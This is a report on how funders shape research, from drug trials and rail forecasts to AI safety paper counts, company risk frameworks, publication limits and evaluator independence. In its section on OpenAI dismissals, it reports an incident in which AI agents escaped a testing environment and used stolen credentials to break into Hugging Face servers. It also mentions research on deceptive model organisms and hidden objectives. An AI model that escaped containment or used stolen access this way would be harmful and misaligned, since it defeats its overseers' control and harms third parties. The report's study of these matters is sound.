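Suppose a new painkiller works better than a placebo but slightly worse than the best drug already on sale. Its maker pays for ten trials against a placebo, and a government pays for ten against that existing drug. Even if every researcher is honest, nearly all the company's trials will favour the new painkiller and most of the government's will not.

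Companies often choose easy comparisons. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another product of the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug. Trials with different comparators answer different questions, so a gap between sponsored and independent results that arises this way is an agenda effect, even though it looks like a results effect.

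Companies also have reason to abandon weak drugs early, which would leave the most promising ones for large, expensive trials. That would make industry-funded results look better without misleading anyone.

Comparing reviews of existing research comes closer to holding the question constant. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, and a colleague compared reviews of whether second-hand smoke is harmful. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero said that the conclusions varied with who had paid for the review, but not with its topic, its date or whether it had been peer reviewed. The choice of question is unlikely to explain this difference. Tobacco companies may still have picked reviewers who already doubted the danger, much as drug companies picked cardiologists in the case that Holman and Bruner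 studied.

### The Cochrane review of drugs and devices

Lundh, Bero and colleagues published the best-known summary of the medical comparisons, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017 through Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It draws on 75 papers that together compare more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

The review gives its findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of industry-funded studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

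| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding (hiding who gets which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

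A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. (The National Academies record of Bero's talk gives the gap as "about 30 times", apparently a slip for about 30%.) We can learn little from the figure for harms, which is compatible with anything from a third fewer favourable results to almost three times as many. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products work, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

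Poor methods do not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups of trials assigned patients by chance, concealed the assignment in advance or kept track of patients, and the industry-funded trials were better at blinding. They conclude that industry funding produces a bias that the standard checks miss. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* points out that a study with sound methods can still favour its funder through the framing of the question, the conduct of the study or incomplete reporting.

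The risk ratios don't show how much of the gap comes from easy comparators, which need not be dishonest. But some of it probably comes from generous write-ups, because an easy comparator doesn't explain why a study's conclusions would not match its own results.

Selective publication also contributes, and company documents have exposed some of it. Bero described 19 industry-funded trials of gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which were never published. In some published papers, the company had replaced the main outcome it had named in advance with one that was statistically significant, a change that someone reading only the paper would be unlikely to notice. The University of Sydney (2017) reported that Bero has called for checks that treat industry funding as a risk in itself.

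### What industry pays to study

Alice Fabbri, Bero and colleagues asked in 2018 whether industry money changes what researchers study, the closest parallel to this report's question about AI. They searched for evidence from any field and found 36 articles. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the results.

- Nineteen articles counted research topics by funder. They showed that industry tends to favour questions about products, processes or activities that it can sell.
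- Seven analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies had set research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, and had spread those agendas through conferences and committees.
- Ten asked researchers about their experience. Those with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses.

Food companies tend to fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to their products, rather than on whole diets. Research funded by the gambling industry tends to emphasise the psychology or genes of people with a gambling addiction. In a study of projects funded by the food industry, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% concerned physical activity and 10% highly processed food. But only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre had disclosed enough detail to analyse, so the figures may not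 describe the whole industry.

The clearest example comes from tobacco companies, five of which funded the Center for Indoor Air Research. The centre sent most of its projects through peer review, and according to Bero, none of those focused on second-hand smoke. They examined topics such as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air. The centre also funded work on second-hand smoke without peer review, and that work appeared in court cases. Bero calls the carpet studies "distracting research", though all of them could have been accurate.

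A comparison of long-term studies of diet and obesity found that topics did not differ significantly by funder, although few of the studies disclosed food-industry money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* describes a wider dispute over whether commercial ties skew academic research. Both sides rely largely on surveys, interviews and case studies, and scientists may not notice what influences their choice of topic.

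The 36 articles are stronger evidence that research agendas differ than that the difference harms the public. Companies can be expected to study their own products, and this does little harm if other funders cover the rest. The internal documents are the best evidence of intent, but they come from industries with a history of scandal. Researchers have since begun to count industry ties in social media research.

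### Forecasts of rail and road traffic

Traffic forecasts are easier to judge than drug trials because they can be compared with later passenger counts. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013), which first appeared in 2005, compared forecasts with first-year traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. It used the forecast that decision-makers had when they approved each project.

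Passenger forecasts for rail projects were on average 106% too high, or about double the actual numbers. That average excludes two unusual German projects, and including them lowers it to 65%. More than nine in ten rail forecasts were too high. Bangkok's $2bn Skytrain was forecast to carry 2.5 times its actual traffic, so it opened with platforms too long for the trains it now runs.

Road forecasts were also inaccurate, and half missed by more than 20%. But the errors were split fairly evenly between overestimates and underestimates, and actual traffic averaged about 10% higher than forecast.

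Flyvbjerg and colleagues think many rail forecasters exaggerated on purpose. Rail projects usually compete harder for public money than roads do, and a high forecast helps win it. The planning scholar Martin Wachs wrote in 1989 that the most effective planner is sometimes one who can "cloak advocacy in the guise of scientific or technical rationality". When Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected explanations for the errors, deliberate slanting was the second most common for rail but not a main one for roads. These explanations came from project managers and other researchers, and the records do not always show which, so it is unclear how many managers admitted to slanting forecasts.

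Optimism is a more innocent explanation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a school curriculum that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years. Its members had based their estimates on their own plans and ignored how such projects usually go. A city building its first railway could easily make the same mistake. Optimism is less able to explain why road forecasts were balanced, unless planners are more realistic about roads because they have built so many.

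Selection can also make the forecasts for funded projects too high, even when the forecasters are honest. Suppose ten cities propose railways that would all carry the same number of passengers, and the forecasts scatter around the true number with a standard deviation of 30%. If the government funds the railway with the highest forecast, that forecast will be about 46% too high on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat fiercer competition for rail money as a motive for exaggeration, but it would also strengthen this selection effect. In this example, selection accounts for less than half of the average error they found for rail, but it would account for more if the forecasts were less accurate.

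The study compared types of project rather than types of funder, so it cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Forecasts of the same railways by people with no stake in building them would help to do so. If those forecasts were also double the actual traffic, exaggeration by promoters could not be the main cause.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend a method that corrects for all three. Forecasters find a group of similar past projects, see how far those forecasts missed, and adjust the new one accordingly. But planners who want a high forecast will not use this method, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues also recommend independent review, publishing forecasts, and ending national grants that a city can spend only on rail. The adjustment is hardest to make for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to calculate it from.

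### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon had an interest in low forecasts of global warming, but its scientists' forecasts were about as accurate as anyone's. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003.

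Between 63% and 83% of the company's projections were consistent with later temperatures, depending on the method of comparison. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, while 18 academic and government projections predicted 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also scored both sets on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged 67% and the academic and government ones 69%.

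Exxon had reasons to want accurate forecasts for its own use. An oil company makes investments that last for decades, and Exxon's corporate planning department ran the exercise that produced one of the projections. As in the theory of the lone decision-maker, information is valuable to a company that can learn it before others react. Exxon scientists also built most of their models with academic co-authors, which would have made the models harder to slant.

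The company's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999, chief executive Lee Raymond said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Company scientists had estimated in the early 1980s that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, which was about right. In 2004, the company still said that scientific uncertainty limited anyone's ability to determine the human role in recent climate change.

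The distortion was in how Exxon released its findings, not in its forecasts. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were published scientific papers, so the company did not simply keep its findings secret, but its executives and advertisements gave the wider public a different message. A comparison of Exxon's published research with independent research would have found little wrong, so such agreement does not show that a company is being candid.

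ExxonMobil and its defenders reject the charge that it misled the public. Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to lawsuits over climate damage and supported campaigns urging investors to sell shares in fossil fuel companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has publicly condemned Exxon's conduct on climate, helped pay for the study by Supran and colleagues. These interests justify caution about the researchers' account of the company's motives, but they matter less for the comparison of projections with temperatures, which anyone can repeat.

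### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 the US Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions, but the makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each side produced science to defend its position. Their solution was the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit that has funded research on the harm from vehicle exhaust since 1980 and gets its core funding equally from the EPA and the vehicle industry. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written by the institute's president at the time, explains how it works.

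1. The funders, outside scientists and environmental groups advise on a research plan every five years.
2. The EPA and the main industry funders approve the institute's board, but the board appoints its two scientific committees without their approval.
3. The first committee awards grants by competition. None of its members may work for the EPA or the main industry funders.
4. The second committee, which has had no part in the study, reviews the results. The institute publishes them all, favourable or not, with the committee's commentary.

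The institute also takes no position on policy, so that nobody can dismiss its studies as defences of its earlier recommendations. These rules largely prevent funders from choosing the researchers, influencing the results or blocking publication, but they leave funders some influence over which questions are studied.

Some of the institute's studies have linked air pollution to ill health, and others have found little effect. In the late 1990s the EPA was considering a new limit on fine particles in the air, based on two studies that linked them to ill health. Industry, Congress and the EPA all called for the data to be reexamined, and the institute's reanalysis confirmed the original conclusions. A later experiment, which exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone, found few effects on the heart. At its funders' urging, the institute then paid three teams to study low levels of fine particles,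 using data on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. All three found links with ill health, which could justify stricter limits on vehicles.

Greenbaum chose these examples, so they may show the institute at its best. A stronger test would compare all its findings with other research on the same pollutants.

Gary Ruskin, who runs the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, told the National Academies workshop that such a partnership would be a "nonstarter" for food and chemicals. His group's research on company documents suggests that Coca-Cola and makers of highly processed food have promoted public–private partnerships to control the debate and head off regulation. Ruskin was objecting to copying the model elsewhere, and he did not identify a biased study by the institute. But his objection shows that joint funding alone is no protection if companies can use the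 partnership for publicity or keep control of the research.

The institute also had advantages that an AI version might lack. The law already required vehicle makers to test for harm, so they could not avoid the question by refusing to fund the institute. Its other main funder was their regulator. A government funding an AI version may want its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals, and so may share their reluctance to look for some harms. Researchers can also measure air pollution and count deaths without a carmaker's permission, but they often need an AI company's consent to study how people use its products.

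## Counts of published AI research by who paid for it

Researchers have recently counted AI papers by topic and funder, a method used in many of the studies of other industries that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed. These counts can suggest an agenda effect, because they show what companies write about and what they leave to others, but they can't detect a results effect, because they don't cover what the papers concluded.

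### Topics at five companies and six universities

The most direct comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six leading American universities.

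1. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", which kept about half the papers.
2. An OpenAI model checked whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178.
3. The model put each of these in one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing, or ethics and bias.
4. Strauss and colleagues then divided the credit for joint papers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper.

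By this count, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities published 3,578. About a sixth of the companies' papers and an eighth of the universities' were about safety or reliability, so the companies did not neglect safety overall.

AI companies concentrated on pre-deployment research, which covers work on a model before release, such as alignment training and capability tests. The number of company papers in this area grew quickly. Companies continued to publish little deployment research, which studies how released AI affects the people and institutions that use it. Work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

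Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for keywords on eight high-risk areas.

| Area | University papers (share of output) | Company papers (share of output) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
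| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies and universities both published little on these areas, and the gap between them was small. Together the areas made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 papers on them in just over five years, instead of 67.

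The differences between research areas partly fit commercial self-interest. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their research to accuracy as universities did, and invented facts annoy paying customers. Companies devoted a third as large a share as universities to misinformation, which mostly harms people other than their customers. But a company afraid of bad publicity should also avoid studying persuasion and addiction, and companies and universities gave those topics about equal shares. The copyright numbers are too small to compare.

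The sorting was also rough. The search for medical papers used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper about patients. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, and many of the others may describe uses of AI rather than its dangers. Alignment papers were all classed as pre-deployment, including some on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), which people encounter in released products. Google wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers, so figures for "companies" mostly describe Google.

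The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study. Its authors work on the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies open their deployment data to outside researchers. A finding that deployment research is scarce supports that recommendation, although the counts in the table weaken the case against companies in particular. A journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), uses the same sample, which ends in March 2025.

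### Which safety work suits a company

In an earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to work out which kinds of safety research a company would do for commercial reasons. They examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wrote the review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and corrected a first version that had missed relevant papers because of a coding error.

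They sorted the papers by hand into 11 categories, using a language model as a check. Four categories held 69 of the 80.

- Improving the way models learn from human feedback: 31 papers.
- Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings: 19.
- Robustness, or behaving well in unusual situations: 10.
- Safety evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities: 9.

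The review covered only technical work on building safe models, so it could not have detected a neglect of deployment research.

Delaney and colleagues asked whether each category would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult people. Even a company that did not care about catastrophes would pay for it. Safety evaluations help a company satisfy regulators, and a company that develops its own evaluations can make them easy to pass.

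AI companies may have reasons to avoid research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately build with a fault, such as a habit of deceiving people, in order to study it. The results can alarm the public and encourage regulation. They can also show that a company knew its products might be unsafe, which could make negligence easier to prove.

Multi-agent safety, the study of dangers that arise when several AI systems interact, has a different problem. If three companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it. Delaney and colleagues predicted that both kinds of work would stay rare at companies, as would attempts to design AI that is safe from the start. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on honesty, power-seeking and control (limiting the damage a model can do even if it has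 bad aims).

The analysis leaves out the values of a company's staff, which seem to matter. Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms despite the weak commercial case for it, and the company has continued that work. In a 2025 experiment, for example, teams of auditors tried to discover a hidden objective that Anthropic researchers had trained into a model.

The field as a whole has changed less. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count posted on the forum LessWrong, found nine papers on control and five on model organisms among 2,328 safety papers at AI conferences. These figures don't show whether the prediction about companies was right, because they cover everyone's papers and companies publish much of their work elsewhere. A related post, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, suggests that safety has become a smaller part of Anthropic's published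 output since 2023, but it gives a short blog post the same weight as a long paper.

### Company papers get more citations

A company can influence what others study with relatively few papers if many researchers read them. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers averaged 22. Google's papers had 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. The true figure for companies is higher, because the data omit about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on human feedback.

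*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (December 2025) classifies papers by funder rather than by the authors' employers. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and identifies funders from the acknowledgements. Industry funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders directly supported about half of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, a much larger share than industry.

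For those later years, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. The study's best-known figures are less reliable. It reports that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of the rest, but it calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so the threshold for "highly cited" differed by group. It was 570 citations for industry-funded papers, 893 for papers with other funding and 380 for those that named no funder.

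The study also describes industry-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that it tends to cite other industry-funded research, but the evidence of insularity is weak. The measured preference was only 2 percentage points above average, and the other two groups had a stronger preference for citing research from their own group.

Citations may reflect usefulness more than influence over research agendas. Researchers routinely cite PyTorch, a programming library that Meta created, because they used it. Reputation may also affect who gets cited. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* suspected that people in AI safety are prejudiced against research from traditional academia.

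### Industry ties that papers do not mention

Comparing companies with universities assumes that universities are independent of companies. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues tested that assumption for a neighbouring field in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). They took 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted funding, employment and joint papers with company staff if these fell within the journals' required disclosure period of three to five years.

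By this standard, 49% of the articles had a tie to industry, but a tie was visible in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Among articles handled by an academic editor, about a third had an editor with a recent tie to industry, and none of those articles disclosed it.

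Articles on why people share misinformation had more industry ties than average, and articles on the dynamics of the platforms themselves had fewer. One would expect this if companies preferred research that attributes problems to users rather than products. But articles on mental health and political behaviour, which companies also have reason to worry about, had about the average share of ties.

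Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether company money had changed what researchers studied or had gone to people who were already studying it. They also defined a tie broadly, so that a joint paper with a Microsoft employee on another subject counts as one. But they probably missed a lot of company funding. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclosed their own interests, including Microsoft funding for a research centre to which two of them belong.

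No equally careful check exists for research on AI risk, but universities depend on companies here too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top AI journals had an author with financial ties to a large technology company. Acknowledgements can also omit free computing power and access to models. If the universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample rely on such help, the comparison may understate how much companies shape the field, because both groups would lean the same way.

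*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that university and company researchers write AI papers together a third to a half as often as they would if authors teamed up at random. How a study assigns credit for these joint papers can greatly change an organization's total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 42 safety papers led by Google DeepMind, but 107 when it includes every paper on which the company had an author or other affiliation.

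### Counts of the whole field in 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest to updating the comparison by funder. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers it counted had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder it tracked. Google DeepMind, MATS (a training programme for safety researchers) and Mila (a Canadian research institute) led the most papers.

Other new counts extend to the end of 2025 but don't sort papers by funder. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of safety papers. Only 0.8% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of papers on AI ethics.

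The most alarming dangers received little direct attention in the same count. Of 2,182 safety papers, 28 were mainly about control, scheming by AI models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro set out to show that AI safety neglects racism against Black people, and their definition of safety excluded most work on social bias. That exclusion helps explain the low share of deployment research, because studies of bias often examine systems in use.

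*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found 10 papers on how AI affects users' thinking and mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. Across four years of papers, it found two on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine.

Their broader definition of safety, which includes discrimination and false information, covered about 12% of papers in 2025, nearly twice the share that Silva and Oduro found for the same year at many of the same conferences. The choice of definition can therefore roughly double or halve the apparent size of the field.

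### From a gap to an influence

The newer counts suggest that a preference for studying models over their users extends well beyond companies. Commercial incentives could still be the cause if academics follow companies' lead, and Chalkidis and Søgaard think they often do. They also list other causes. Regulation draws attention to some harms. A violent or obscene answer is easier to recognise than a slow loss of skill, which may only show over many conversations. Academics also need to publish often, which favours problems with existing data and quick results. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers used automated measurements and about 1% studied people.

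Beliefs could also explain much of the pattern. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities both to commercial motives and to a philosophy that puts rare catastrophes ahead of everyday harms, but their counts cannot separate the two causes.

The counts may have missed some research. Companies do not publish everything they learn, and Delaney and colleagues note that work on resisting attacks is especially likely to stay private because it could help attackers. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical documents that seven AI developers released with their models. Discrimination appeared in these documents from the beginning, so companies paid some attention to bias even though universities wrote most of the papers. Deskilling and addiction were also rare in the documents. Studies of those harms may appear in psychology or medical journals, which a count of AI conference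 papers leaves out.

A small share of papers can also be appropriate, because some problems need little research and one large trial of a medical chatbot may be worth more than 50 small papers. A steady share can hide growth, too. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers from 2020 to 2025, but the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences grew.

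A case where a company's interests changed would provide better evidence, and addiction may be one. Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction from either the companies or the universities up to March 2025. By then, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, faced lawsuits accusing it of designing them to be addictive. Such suits give companies a new financial stake in the question. If company research on addiction grows or stops after a suit while independent research keeps its earlier pace, incentives would be a likely cause. But a lawsuit can also convince engineers that a danger is real, so the most useful comparison would be between companies that face such suits and companies that do not.

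## What AI companies choose to test, publish and withhold

Paper counts cover only what companies published. Some of the decisions behind those papers are also known, because companies publish their testing plans, former staff complain publicly, and outside evaluators describe the terms they worked under. An AI company that studies its own models pays the researchers, controls their access and usually approves what they publish, so it can use all four routes of influence.

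### Which dangers get tested

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers they will test new models for and the precautions they will take if a model proves too capable. Staff can still study other dangers, but under the framework, a model's release does not depend on the results.

OpenAI began with four risk categories in its trial framework of December 2023: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; model autonomy; and persuasion, meaning changing what people believe or do. It graded each model from low to critical in each category and promised not to release any model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the model rated medium only in persuasion, a result OpenAI called borderline.

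In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this list with the one in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of its dangers needed solutions from society as a whole. According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, instead of testing for persuasion before release, the company would restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations afterwards.

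These criteria are reasonable for a policy about sudden catastrophes. A pathogen can kill thousands of people in weeks, while propaganda works slowly, and it is hard to measure how much a chatbot influenced an election. But the criteria also exclude slow and scattered harms, which a self-interested company gains most by not studying. Requiring a danger to be measurable is also partly circular, because researchers may have no way to measure a harm until someone pays them to develop one.

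The change also replaced a public rating with monitoring that uses data only OpenAI holds. OpenAI has published some of this information in reports on propaganda campaigns it caught using its models, but the company decides which campaigns to describe. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns readers not to rely on the framework's own list of changes because it is incomplete.

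Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November, the company included manipulation tests and rated the model below the level that would call for extra precautions.

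Google and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers, so commercial interest alone did not determine whether their frameworks covered manipulation, though it may have influenced how each company defined the danger. A chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking for six hours a day would probably fall outside both frameworks.

### Limits on publication

Most of the evidence about what companies refuse to publish comes from unnamed staff. After speaking to seven current and former research scientists, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The company placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. The main motive seems to have been competition, and the embargo delays favorable findings as well as unfavorable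 ones.

One employee said that the company had become unwilling to publish papers showing that its Gemini models were less capable or less safe than rivals. Another source said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it would look like retaliation. If that is right, narrow self-interest does not fully explain what the company withholds, since the paper would have embarrassed a competitor.

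A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block papers on security flaws, but publishes them after the affected company has had a chance to fix the problem. The same person said the new rules were meant to help researchers, who had been frustrated by spending time on work that DeepMind would not approve. Sparing researchers that frustration is considerate, but it also means that DeepMind's control over publication influences which projects they start.

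WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two members of its economic research team leaving. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesman said the company had hired its first chief economist and widened its economic research.

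Kwon's reason for doing more than publishing does not justify publishing less. OpenAI did publish an awkward result in September 2025, the month Cunningham left. In GDPval, its comparison of AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, the best-performing model came from its rival Anthropic. Graders rated that model's work as good as or better than the professionals' in nearly half of cases. That finding could alarm workers but also help sell AI to employers, so its release is a poor guide to whether OpenAI would publish a finding with no commercial use.

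### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

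The first press reports included an allegation that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It gave no specifics and did not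 link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and point out that the story had undermined their own work. They also answer the other charges one by one.

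- Korbak says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood, and that close contact with METR was necessary to build trust. He has said separately that OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
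- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them.

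Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers said that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation, so Korbak could have shared something in good faith that the company later decided was not allowed. OpenAI's silence about the details proves little, since employers often avoid discussing former staff for legal reasons. By Wang's account, her dismissal did not involve METR. That fits OpenAI's claim about handling information somewhat better than Balesni's claim about safety, unless the email was a pretext.

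The dismissals came too late to change METR's report on the break-in, but they could affect the next investigation. Whatever OpenAI intended, METR's next contact there now has a reason to tell METR less. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise and sets clear rules for staff who deal with evaluators, the suspicion will be much less plausible.

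### Who pays the evaluator and who approves the text

METR and Redwood Research, the two groups OpenAI brought in after the break-in, both rely on donations, and Redwood has a large grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). OpenAI still controlled what both groups could examine.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard for independence under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to sell services built on Anthropic's Claude models. The income is probably small for a firm of Accenture's size, but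 METR avoids ties of this kind.

METR has criticised Anthropic without losing access. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated as very low the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic released METR's review alongside it. The following spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that a later report, on AI taking over research, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access that autumn.

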